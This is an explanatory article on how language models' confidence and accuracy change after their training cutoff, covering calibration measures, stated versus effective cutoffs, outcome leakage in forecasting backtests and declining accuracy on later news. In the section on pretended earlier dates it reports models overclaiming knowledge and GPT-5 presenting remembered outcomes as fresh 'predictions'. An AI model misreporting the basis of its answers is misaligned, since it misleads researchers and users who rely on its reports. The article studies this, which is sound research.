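# How language models' confidence holds up after their training cutoff

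## What does it mean for confidence to hold up after a training cutoff?

A large language model learns patterns from a very large collection of text and then writes new text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The collection stops at some date, called the model's training cutoff. People still ask these models about elections, prices and laws that came later, and about events that haven't happened yet. A model working from memory will tend to get more of those questions wrong, but its confidence can still hold up if it falls along with its accuracy. Similarly, a weather forecaster who moves to an unfamiliar country makes more mistakes at first, but can quote less extreme probabilities, and it can still rain on 60% of the days for which the forecast was 60%.

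### Why models have a cutoff

Developers build a model in stages. Anthropic (2026), the company behind the Claude models, describes "pretraining" on large and varied datasets, followed by substantial "post-training" that turns the result into a useful assistant. Testing and release come after that, so a new model is already a little out of date. In a typical case, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives a release date of September 1, 2026 for that model and training data that ends in June. The gap grows for as long as a model stays in use. The same page lists a cutoff of February 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic still offered at that point, about a year and a half later. By late November, Anthropic's *Models overview* gave a cutoff of June 2026 for all four current models. A published cutoff can also be later than the point where a model's knowledge gives out. *LLMs Don't Know What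 They Know* (2026) reports that *Llama-3.3-70B*, an open model from Meta, dropped to chance accuracy ten quarters before its stated cutoff.

Constant retraining from scratch would cost too much, so researchers look for cheaper updates, though an update only moves the cutoff forward. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on 114 monthly snapshots of the web, in order, from 2013 to 2024. Models that trained only on each new month forgot much of the older material. Mixing old text back in brought their performance close to that of a series of models retrained from scratch every two years, with 2.6 times less computing. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, continued training six small open models on later text, and five of the six improved on questions about later news. Individual answers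 changed more than the averages suggest. OLMo2-7B, for example, went from wrong to right on 25% of the later true-or-false questions and from right to wrong on 13%.

Developers also give models newer information by hand. Willison (2026), a software developer, published a passage from the standing instructions that Anthropic gives Claude Opus 5. In it, Anthropic describes releasing two other models on June 9, 2026, suspending access to them three days later to comply with US export controls, and restoring it on July 1. These events came after Claude Opus 5's training data ended, so the instructions are its only source for them. OpenAI likewise tells developers that a model's knowledge of current events depends on its cutoff, and that they can supply newer information. Retrieval does this automatically by searching for documents and placing them in the model's input.

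### Reading confidence from a model

Confidence here means the probability that a model assigns to an answer. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) sorts methods for estimating it into three groups.

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the model for it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, used a prompt that requests "your best guess and the probability that it is correct", on a scale from 0 to 1. The probability the model gives is its stated confidence.

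A second family of methods uses the probabilities the model computes for each token as it writes. Kim and Kang take the geometric mean of these probabilities over the answer, so that a long answer does not score lower just because it is long. These methods require access to the model's internals, which some commercial services withhold.

Measuring agreement among repeated answers needs no such access. The researcher asks the same question several times and checks how closely the answers match. *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues, 2024) tested one such method, SelfCheckGPT, which compares an answer with a batch of others and lowers that answer's score when the others contradict it. Agreement can mislead, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

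Some methods combine a model's stated confidence with its token probabilities. In one test, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) starts the stated number with "0." and averages all ten possible next digits, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using the single digit the model would have written.

These readings can differ widely for the same answer. Kim and Kang kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. Across five open models and four sets of questions, the average token score was 0.149 when the answer followed a bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that originally produced it. Most of these models would look underconfident by the first figure, and all of them would look overconfident by the second.

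According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), stated confidence can be better calibrated than token probabilities in models post-trained on human feedback, but it remains sensitive to the wording of the prompt. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that confidence is usually somewhat more accurate when the model is asked for it after answering rather than before. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that a stated number may be a way of talking that the model learned from text, with little connection to any internal uncertainty. That study's factuality tests leave out claims whose truth changes over time, which are the claims that a cutoff affects most, so good results on timeless facts may not carry over to them. Because the way confidence is measured affects the result, a comparison of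 confidence before and after a cutoff is of little use unless the method stays the same.

### Calibration and its measures

A model is well calibrated when its confidence agrees with how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions at 0.8 confidence, 80 should be correct. In symbols, for every level of confidence *p*,

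$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

A reliability diagram shows calibration by grouping answers into bins by confidence (70–80%, 80–90% and so on) and plotting the share of right answers in each bin against the bin's average confidence. If a model is perfectly calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean the model is overconfident, with average confidence higher than its share of right answers.

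The expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average distance between confidence and accuracy across the bins, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here *n<sub>b</sub>* is the number of answers in bin *b* and *N* is the total. The choice of bins is arbitrary and can change the result, especially when each bin holds few answers. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) drew the diagram for one set of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using nine, ten and eleven bins, and the three diagrams were drastically different. On larger sets of roughly 700 to 1,200 questions, Kim and Kang found that changing how they estimated ECE shifted their comparisons by less than 0.03.

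Guo and colleagues found that a deep image classifier was more accurate than a small older one but also much more overconfident. They also found a simple fix, "temperature scaling", which adjusts all of a model's confidence scores with a single number that researchers fit on held-out examples. The fix assumes that those examples resemble the model's later inputs, and a training cutoff breaks that assumption. Overconfidence varies among neural networks, however. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found that the newest image classifiers were among the best calibrated and lost less of their calibration on unfamiliar data.

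The Brier score takes in accuracy and confidence together. It is the mean squared difference between each forecast probability *p<sub>i</sub>* and the outcome *y<sub>i</sub>*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower Brier scores are better, and anyone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. The score is "proper", meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected result by giving the true probability. The event being forecast may be "this answer is right" or "the thing in question happens", which causes confusion because in the second case a 10% forecast is a confident "no". In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, for example, Nel (2025) asks models for the probability of "yes" on questions from the prediction market Kalshi.

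Because some sets of questions are harder than others, researchers often compare the score with that of a constant forecast equal to the base rate, the share of events that happened, which is written here as *r*:

$$\text{Brier skill score} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier}}{r(1-r)}$$

Zero means the forecasts are no better than always predicting the base rate, and a negative value means they are worse. In Nel's sample of 300 questions, 40% resolved "yes", so always forecasting 40% gives a Brier score of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The comparison is slightly unfair, since nobody knows a sample's base rate until its questions have resolved.

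### Ignorance and misplaced confidence

Suppose a model answers every yes-or-no question with 80% confidence and is right on 80% of the questions about the period before its cutoff. Each right answer scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each wrong one scores 0.8² = 0.64, so its Brier score on those questions is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16.

On post-cutoff questions, the same model is right only 60% of the time. If its confidence stays at 80%, the score becomes 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.28, which is worse than answering 50% to everything. If its confidence drops to 60%, the score is 0.24.

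When a model gives the same confidence *c* to every answer and is right with frequency *a*, the score splits into two parts:

$$\text{Brier} = a(1-a) + (c-a)^2$$

| Case | Right | Confidence | Loss from ignorance | Loss from misplaced confidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cutoff | 80% | 80% | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| After, confidence unchanged | 60% | 80% | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
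| After, confidence falls to match | 60% | 60% | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| After, always 50% | 60% | 50% | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

Ignorance accounts for 0.08 of the rise from 0.16 to 0.28, and misplaced confidence for the other 0.04. The model would need information it lacks to reduce its ignorance, but it could remove the 0.04 without learning anything, by lowering its stated confidence to match its accuracy. Because the penalty grows with the square of the gap between confidence and accuracy, total certainty would have added 0.16 instead of 0.04. Dimitriadis and colleagues use a more general version of this split for forecasts that vary from question to question. It includes another term that improves the score when forecasts distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. That term is zero for a model that always gives the same number.

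The word "ignorance" fits only while accuracy stays above one half. On open-ended questions, a model can be wrong nine times in ten, give each answer 10% confidence, and get a Brier score of 0.09. Its confidence matches its accuracy even though its answers are of little use, which is one reason to report accuracy separately.

The table also shows that "confidence degrades after the cutoff" can mean either that confidence falls or that it becomes less reliable. In the third row, confidence falls by 20 points but is as reliable as before, while in the second row it stays the same but is no longer reliable. Confidence holds up if it stays reliable, and on post-cutoff questions it often has to fall to do so.

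### How average calibration can hide the failure

Suppose half the questions are on familiar topics, where the model is right 90% of the time, and half are on new ones, where it is right 50% of the time. The model gives 70% confidence on every question. Because it is right 70% of the time overall, its single point on the reliability diagram is on the diagonal and its ECE is zero. But its confidence doesn't indicate which questions are new. Its Brier score is 0.21, which would have improved to 0.17 if the model had given 90% on the familiar half and 50% on the new half.

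In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) call the missing 0.04 "grouping loss", the error added by giving one confidence score to cases whose true probabilities differ. In their example, a classifier gives a group of patients a 60% risk of cancer, and 60% of them do have it, but everyone in one subgroup is ill and only 20% of the other subgroup are. By their breakdown, the earlier score of 0.21 consists of zero calibration loss, 0.04 of grouping loss and 0.17 that no forecaster could remove. (They add up the squared error over every possible answer, which doubles all these figures for a yes-or-no question. Some other authors do the same, so Brier scores from different papers may not be on the same scale.) They detected grouping loss in existing vision and language models, notably on data that differed from the training data.

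Language models show the pattern with ordinary facts. Chen and colleagues asked Mistral-7B, a small open model, for the birth dates of 5,000 people and measured its confidence by how much its repeated answers agreed. Overall, its confidence was close to its accuracy. Calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people.

An average of this kind also depends on the mix of questions, which changes over time. If new questions grow from half of the total to 80% and the model stays the same, it is right 58% of the time but still 70% confident. Its ECE, which was zero only because old and new questions were evenly split, rises to 0.12. Its Brier score rises to about 0.26, which is worse than a constant forecast of 50% would get.

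The practical solution is to score old and new questions separately, which in the example would show confidence 20 points too low on the familiar half and 20 points too high on the new half. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) takes this approach, splitting 500 questions by publication date at each model's cutoff. DeepSeek R1, with a cutoff of July 2024, has 119 questions from before its cutoff and 381 from after, while a model with a cutoff of August 2025 has 377 from before and 123 from after.

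Another check is the AUROC, the probability that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting half. The model that gives 70% to everything scores 0.5, no better than chance, while matched confidence would score 0.74. AUROC measures only how confidence ranks the answers, so a model can score well and still be consistently overconfident.

### Three kinds of novelty

Questions about the period after the cutoff can be new in different ways, but dividing questions at the cutoff treats them all alike. The simplest kind of novelty comes from the passage of time. Even without major events, officials retire, prices drift, and software is updated, so each month a little more of what the model learned stops being true. It would be sensible for the model's confidence to decline gradually as this happens.

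An event that was improbable beforehand is different, because it can happen even a week after the cutoff. In June 2026, for example, a government order led a company to withdraw two AI models three days after their release. Events that a forecaster gives a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, so a single shock isn't enough to show that the 5% was wrong. A collection of shocks isn't enough either if the researcher chose them because they happened. A fair test must also include crises that did not occur, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will look overconfident on a test made up entirely of surprises.

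The third kind is a relevance shift, a sudden rise in the importance of a subject that was minor in the training data. For example, a provincial official might unexpectedly become head of government. Within a day, many people would be asking about her early career. Most of the answers would be years old, but few people asked about them before, and the model has seen little text on the subject. Its confidence may be less reliable on such questions. In the birth-date test, Chen and colleagues found that Mistral-7B's confidence was better calibrated for people with many Wikipedia pages linking to them than for obscure people. Sorting questions by date would miss this kind of shift, because information about the official's early career was on the web long before the cutoff and would count as familiar.

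## Where does a model's knowledge end, and does the model know?

Sorting questions into old and new requires a cutoff date, and most models have at least three. The stated cutoff is the date the developer publishes. The self-reported cutoff is the date the model gives when asked. The effective cutoff is the date up to which tests show that the model knows facts. These dates can be far apart. For Grok-4, xAI gives November 2024, while the model gives a date about a year earlier.

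### Why knowledge thins out early

A cutoff limits how recent the training text can be, but most of the text is much older. Developers take a large share of it from Common Crawl, a public archive of repeated web crawls, and a crawl from 2023 includes pages written long before. As a rough measure, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, counted how often each year follows the word "In" in the training data of OLMo2, an open model whose data runs to December 2023. The most frequent year was 2008 in the main collection and 2010 in a smaller, higher-quality one that the model trained on afterwards.

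In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) estimated models' effective cutoffs for Wikipedia using perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a passage. Perplexity is low when the passage resembles the training text. They collected a version of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages for every month from April 2016 to April 2023, and took the month with the lowest perplexity as the model's effective cutoff. For models trained on the Pile, an open collection from 2020, that month was March 2020, the date of the Pile's Wikipedia copy. For the RedPajama model, it was in mid-2019, even though the training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023.

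The cause was old copies of pages. Over 80% of the Wikipedia pages in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023, and many came in through the web sweeps. Developers run software to remove duplicates, but it missed pages that differed only in spacing or citation numbering. The Pile had a sharp cutoff because its makers deliberately included their Wikipedia copy three times. A model trained on a version of the Pile without those repeats had an earlier, less distinct cutoff. A model may therefore have been trained on the current version of a tax rule once and the old version many times, and a user could not tell this from its stated cutoff.

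Perplexity is a poor guide to when the training data ends. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that it missed the cutoff by an average of 2.7 years across 13 models. Their own method gives a model an opening such as "In 1960 there" and checks whether "was" or "will" is the more likely next word. The year in which the present and future tenses became more likely than the past was within about ten months of the cutoff on average. For RedPajama's 7-billion-parameter model, whose data ends in June 2023, a monthly version of this test gave January 2023, while perplexity gave June 2019. The gap would make sense if verb tense reflects how far the data reaches and perplexity reflects the period most of it comes from.

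### Testing models on dated news

Measuring perplexity requires token probabilities, which are unavailable for many commercial models, so researchers ask those models questions instead. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,713 questions based on news reports from 2021 to 2025, about seven for each week. They kept only questions that people could not reliably have answered before the event. Models could reply "I don't know". A second model graded each answer from 0 to 2 against a reference answer, and an algorithm looked for dates at which the average grade dropped abruptly.

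| Model | Stated cutoff | Self-reported cutoff | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | April 2025 | February 2023, January 2025 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
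| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

For GPT-4o, the cutoff date the model gives, the date its knowledge drops off and the stated cutoff all agree. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gives a date two years before its knowledge drops off, and the drop comes ten months before the stated cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4's average grade was 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 until December 2024 and 0.05 after that, so its knowledge was weaker for almost two years before it nearly disappeared.

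Pęzik and colleagues suggest that multiple drops come from separate stages of training. That may be part of the explanation, but at least a dozen models from nine developers have their first drop in February 2023, and nine developers are unlikely to have ended a training stage at the same time. The shared date seems more likely to come from a feature of the web data they share or of the questions.

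A low grade can also mean that a model has learned to decline questions about recent events, regardless of what it knows. After its last drop, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of questions. GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32%, and Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, declined 13%.

### Claims of knowledge

*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* avoids this problem by making models choose an answer even when they say they don't know it. Its benchmark, FinDendro, contains 2,226 dated US facts from 1999 to 2026: 1,353 monthly economic figures such as inflation, 540 month-end share prices, and 333 monthly outcomes for the Federal Reserve's interest rate. In the plain version of a question, the model picks from four values spaced about one typical monthly change apart, or, for interest rates, from "raised", "lowered" and "unchanged". In the version that tests self-knowledge, each answer appears twice, once with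 "I know this value" and once as a best guess with "I do not know this value".

Economic figures often barely move from month to month, so a model could do well by repeating the previous value. That method works for 47% of the numerical facts, so the researchers leave those facts out when they measure accuracy. The Federal Reserve left its rate unchanged in 78% of months, so they score rises, cuts and unchanged months separately and average the three results. These controls leave 1,340 facts, and guessing on them gives an accuracy of about 27%.

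| Model | Right | Claims to know | Right when claiming to know | Right when disclaiming | Knowledge ends | Claims end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% | Q2 2021 | Q1 2023 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% | near chance throughout | 2024 |
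| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% | near chance throughout | 2024 |

GPT-5 answers 76% of the controlled facts correctly but claims to know only 38%. The gap is a little smaller than it looks, because some right answers are lucky. If GPT-5 knows a share *k* of the facts and guesses the rest at 27%, then

$$k + 0.27\,(1-k) = 0.76, \qquad k \approx 0.67$$

The two percentages also cover different facts, since the 38% is a share of all 2,226. A cleaner comparison uses only the controlled facts from before GPT-5's knowledge ends. GPT-5 disclaimed 46% of those but got 75% of the disclaimed ones right. It got 33% right after its knowledge ends.

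Llama-3.3-70B, in contrast, claims too much knowledge. It continues to claim that it knows facts until early 2023, seven quarters after its accuracy falls to chance in mid-2021. The two small Qwen models claim to know about 70% of the facts, but their accuracy is not far above guessing. A general instruction to claim less knowledge would help these models but make GPT-5 worse. It wouldn't even suit Llama-3.3-70B on every subject. That model claims to know 53% of the economic figures and gets 32% right, but it gets more share prices right than it claims to know. GPT-5's gap is also widest on share prices, where it gets 59% right but claims to know only 5%.

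The claims do carry some information. All four of the larger models are more accurate on facts they claim to know, and GPT-5 disclaimed practically every controlled fact from after its knowledge ended, while Llama-3.3-70B disclaimed only 78%. But part of this difference in accuracy comes from the date alone, because models tend to claim old facts and disclaim recent ones. When the researchers compared facts from the same period, GPT-5's advantage on claimed facts shrank from 34 percentage points to 18, and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 17 to 8. GPT-4o had the largest same-period advantage, at 39 points. GPT-5's claims are therefore a good guide to which years its knowledge covers, but are less reliable for individual facts within those years.

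A choice between "know" and "do not know" is a crude measure of confidence, because a model that is 60% sure can't express that. Picking the right share price out of four is also easier than recalling it. Some of GPT-5's disclaimers may therefore be reasonable. The end dates also depend on the threshold the researchers chose. With a lower threshold, the delay between when GPT-4o's knowledge ends and when it stops claiming to know grows from one quarter to six, while Llama-3.3-70B's delay stays at six or seven quarters.

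Llama-3.3-70B's knowledge ends in mid-2021 on this test but in September 2023 on news questions. Both results can be right, since a major news story appears on thousands of pages, while the average exchange rate for one month appears on very few. A model has no single effective cutoff, so researchers have to measure the cutoff on the kind of fact their study will use.

### Pretending that it is an earlier date

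Waiting for new events takes months, so researchers often run a backtest, in which a model forecasts past events. The risk is that the model's training data included the outcomes. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) gives the example of a model that is given a Federal Reserve statement from 2021 and predicts that inflation will rise. The model may have inferred this from the statement, or its training data may have covered the inflation that followed.

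A common safeguard is to tell the model to answer as if it were an earlier date. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* tested this by asking models to predict each fact, with and without an instruction to assume it was the last day of the month before. Without the instruction, GPT-5 claimed to already know the outcome in 39% of cases. With it, the figure fell to 1%, but accuracy barely changed, from 76% to 75%. Llama-3.3-70B's claims fell from 63% to zero and GPT-4o's from 33% to 4%, again with almost no change in accuracy. DeepSeek-V3.2's claims rose from 37% to 46%.

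The researchers told GPT-5 that it was December 31, 2020 and asked for Intel's closing price at the end of January. Its response disclaimed knowledge of the outcome and "predicted" $55.51, which was exactly right. In a backtest on the period covered by GPT-5's training data, 99% of its answers would be labeled predictions, and 82% of those would be right. Its accuracy on later facts is 39%, so a researcher who trusted the labels would expect it to be about twice as accurate as it is.

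Van Adrichem and colleagues found a similar split between what a model states and what it has absorbed. They fine-tuned a small OLMo2 model to use a date in its instructions and then gave it 351 "current" years. It stated the right year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. In newer models from Google and Alibaba, the tenses followed the instruction for at most 53% of the years. An instruction can easily override the year a model learned to state in post-training, but the model's sense of which years are past comes from pretraining and is much harder to change.

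Remembered outcomes distort measures of calibration as well as accuracy. If a model gives 95% to outcomes it remembers, it will look well calibrated in a backtest, but the same confidence about real future events could be badly misplaced. If it gives 60% to every prediction, as a cautious forecaster might, but is right 82% of the time because it remembers the outcomes, it will look underconfident.

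### How outcomes leak into a backtest

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) distinguishes leakage through the data that researchers supply from leakage stored in the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Hiding later documents from the model does not remove what it has memorised. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) collected examples of both kinds of leakage, and of questions that reveal their own answers.

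In one of their examples, GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, replied that it had no record of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the researchers' instructions put its cutoff in November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15. This suggests that the model knew about the meeting but doesn't prove it, because newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October and the model could have guessed the day. Standing instructions can also give a model information from after its cutoff. Claude's cutoff at the time was November 2024, but its instructions reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration on January 20, 2025.

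Search engines can also leak information from after the forecast date. Many forecasting systems search for news, and in a backtest the researcher restricts the search to pages from before that date. But publication dates on the web are unreliable. A search limited to January through September 2024 returned a page dated January 14 that mentioned Nihon Hidankyo's Nobel Peace Prize, which was announced in October. Even when the dates are correct, the ranking of pages can reflect later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and allowed only pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which few people outside the field had heard of before the pandemic.

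A question's inclusion in a test can also reveal its answer. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100, and a researcher uses the question for a backtest in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question can only have an answer by 2025 if the answer is no. By the researchers' count, at least 3.8% of the questions in one published benchmark and 10% in another allow this kind of deduction.

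Questions that researchers write afterwards from news reports have a related flaw, because newspapers seldom report what didn't happen. One benchmark includes a question about whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would think to ask this unless it had happened. A small language model from 2021, trained on earlier questions from the benchmark and given no news, scored over 80% on its yes-or-no questions.

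Training a model to forecast can leak outcomes from one question to another. A model that has already learned who won an election can easily "predict" who wins the primary. And when a test compares models with people, the models may have read the people's forecasts. For example, the prediction site Manifold has hosted bets since May 2023 on whether AI would earn at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and many bettors have explained their reasoning. Paleka and colleagues argue that readers cannot rule out that these flaws inflated published results, though they do not show that any did.

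### Getting models to withhold what they know

Two projects from 2026 try to make models better at pretending that the date is earlier. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) changes only the prompt. Before answering, the model writes one short sentence restating its pretended cutoff, then another recalling relevant facts from before that date, with their years. The answers to the hardest test questions depend on an event after the pretended cutoff that the questions never mention. On these, the two steps together raised GPT-4o's success rate from 50.5% to 66.4%, and Llama-3.3-70B's from 39.0% to 58.6%. Telling GPT-4o to think step by step instead lowered its rate to 25.1%, perhaps because a longer chain of reasoning gives the later facts more chances to come up.

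They also asked Llama-3.3-70B whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, with pretended cutoffs between zero and nine years before the event. Its success rate rose from 72% to 89.5%. But the correct answer was always "no", so a model that had only become more likely to answer "no" would also have improved.

Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, measured how often recent models leak later knowledge when told to answer as of an earlier date. When that date was one day before an event, GPT-5.4 gave the real outcome 50% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 44%. When it was 30 days before, GPT-5.4 fell to 7% and Claude Opus 4.6 to 5%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only to 41%. Models leaked less when told to use only information from before a date than when told to assume that it was that date, and both instructions worked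 better before the question than after it.

One remedy is to train the model as a critic. A stronger model examines sample answers, points out any facts from after the simulated date, and judges whether each answer is allowed. The smaller model learns to produce these critiques. This cut leakage on single events from 76.75% to 0.75% in Qwen2.5-7B, while ordinary training on correct answers cut it only to 35.5%. In longer, Wikipedia-style texts, leakage fell less, from 22% of claims to 14%.

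The near-zero figure needs careful interpretation because the test counts any answer that matches the real outcome as a leak, and a well-informed person would also have predicted some events correctly the day before they happened. A model that almost never matches the outcome may be avoiding reasonable predictions as well as remembered ones. It would then show no hindsight, but it would be a poor stand-in for a forecaster of the time, and its confidence would be hard to interpret.

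Another approach is to train models only on text from before a chosen year, so that they contain no later information. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* tested 11 such models with training cutoffs between 2014 and 2022. Their accuracy was between 25% and 30% on facts from before their cutoffs and about the same on later ones, so the test gave no evidence that they had learned the earlier facts. The models the researchers describe have only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

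*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* recommends starting a backtest after the point where the model's measured knowledge ends. For Llama-3.3-70B on share prices, that would be mid-2021, but a backtest on political questions from the same date would include two years of news partly covered by the model's knowledge. Many studies, including Nel's test with Kalshi questions, start from the stated cutoff instead, and Paleka and colleagues advise adding a few months as a margin. The model's release date is safer still, provided that the developer doesn't change the weights or the standing instructions afterwards. A later start leaves fewer resolved questions to test on, especially for the newest models. Live forecasting tournaments avoid leakage by collecting predictions before anyone knows the outcome, but the predictions can't be scored until then.

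## How much does accuracy fall after the cutoff?

Lazaridou and colleagues (2021) defined temporal generalization as a model's ability to do well on text from after its training period, and measured it with perplexity. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2025) reports their finding that the perplexity of Transformer-XL, an early language model, rose on text from after its training data ended.

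Rising perplexity doesn't necessarily mean worse answers. Perplexity is averaged over every token in a passage, so new surnames, slang and product names raise it even when a question doesn't depend on them. It can also be low when a model predicts almost all of a news report well but gets the winner's name wrong.

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, repeated this kind of test on recent web text. They trained a separate small model on each year of three large collections, starting with 2013, and tested it on the other years. Some years are harder to predict for any model, so they subtracted the loss of a model trained on the test year itself:

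$$\Delta L(s,t) = L(s,t) - L(t,t)$$

*s* is the training year, *t* is the test year, and *L* is the loss, the logarithm of perplexity. The extra loss grew smoothly with the gap between the two years and was larger when the test year came after the training year than when it came before. Some of the change in the text comes from how people collect it. In 2017, for example, Common Crawl began to cover many more sites, and the number of websites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two.

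### Five years of news questions

Dai and colleagues built a benchmark called Daily Oracle that tests answers instead. Their analysis uses 16,783 true-or-false questions and 14,727 four-option multiple-choice questions, all generated from news published between January 2020 and December 2024. A program picks six articles a day from five American outlets, three at random and three from the day's biggest stories. A language model then writes two true-or-false questions about each article, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no", and two multiple-choice questions. A typical multiple-choice question is which player will go on the New York Mets' injured list before the game on May 29, 2024.

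A language model then scores every question on seven criteria, such as whether the answer was unknown before the article appeared, and the researchers keep those that score at least 13 out of 14. This filter is imperfect. One published example asks how many US states the total solar eclipse of April 2024 would cross, which astronomers had calculated long before. When four people checked 60 questions, they agreed barely more often than chance on which ones could not have been answered in advance.

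In the closed-book setting, eight models answered from memory alone. Between the start and the end of the period, their average accuracy fell from 64.68% to 50.74% on true-or-false questions and from 58.30% to 51.69% on multiple-choice ones. These are declines of 13.9 and 6.6 percentage points, which the paper reports as 21.55% and 11.33% of the starting accuracy. Guessing would score 50% on true-or-false questions and 25% on multiple-choice ones, so by the end of 2024 the average model was close to guessing on true-or-false questions but still scored twice the chance level on multiple-choice ones. A language model wrote the wrong multiple-choice options, so they may be too easy to rule out.

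The table shows average accuracy in the first and last years, and the average yearly change before and after the cutoff. The yearly changes are also relative to earlier accuracy.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Question type | 2020 | 2024 | Yearly change before cutoff | Yearly change after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | True/false | 81.2% | 64.3% | −4.8% | −12.4% |
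| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | Multiple-choice | 76.9% | 61.8% | −6.3% | −11.8% |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | True/false | 69.7% | 56.9% | −5.8% | −2.0% |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | Multiple-choice | 70.6% | 51.6% | −4.2% | −18.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | True/false | 62.9% | 56.1% | −4.3% | −3.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | Multiple-choice | 50.3% | 43.1% | +0.1% | −0.3% |

Dai and colleagues give a cutoff for five of the eight models, which makes ten combinations of model and question type. Accuracy fell faster after the cutoff in six of them, though one of the six is GPT-3.5's tiny change on multiple-choice questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell two to three times as fast after its cutoff as before, and GPT-4's fell more than four times as fast on multiple-choice questions. On true-or-false questions, the declines for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 slowed after their cutoffs, perhaps partly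 because a model with 57% accuracy can't fall much further before it reaches the level of guessing.

The averages can also hide a large drop. GPT-3.5's multiple-choice accuracy fell from 50.4% in 2021 to 44.4% in 2022, the first full year after its cutoff, but neither of its yearly averages shows this drop. The averages also cover very different lengths of time, since GPT-3.5 has more than three years of questions after its cutoff and Claude 3.5 Sonnet has eight months.

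### Other reasons for the decline

Accuracy was already falling before the cutoff in most cases, so the cutoff can't explain all of the decline. The drop became steeper around September 2021 for every model, including those whose training data ran years past that date. Dai and colleagues suggest that web collections contain more text about the period before then, and that many sites began to block data-collecting software after ChatGPT's release. These explanations would fit the finding that a model's effective cutoff is often earlier than its stated one.

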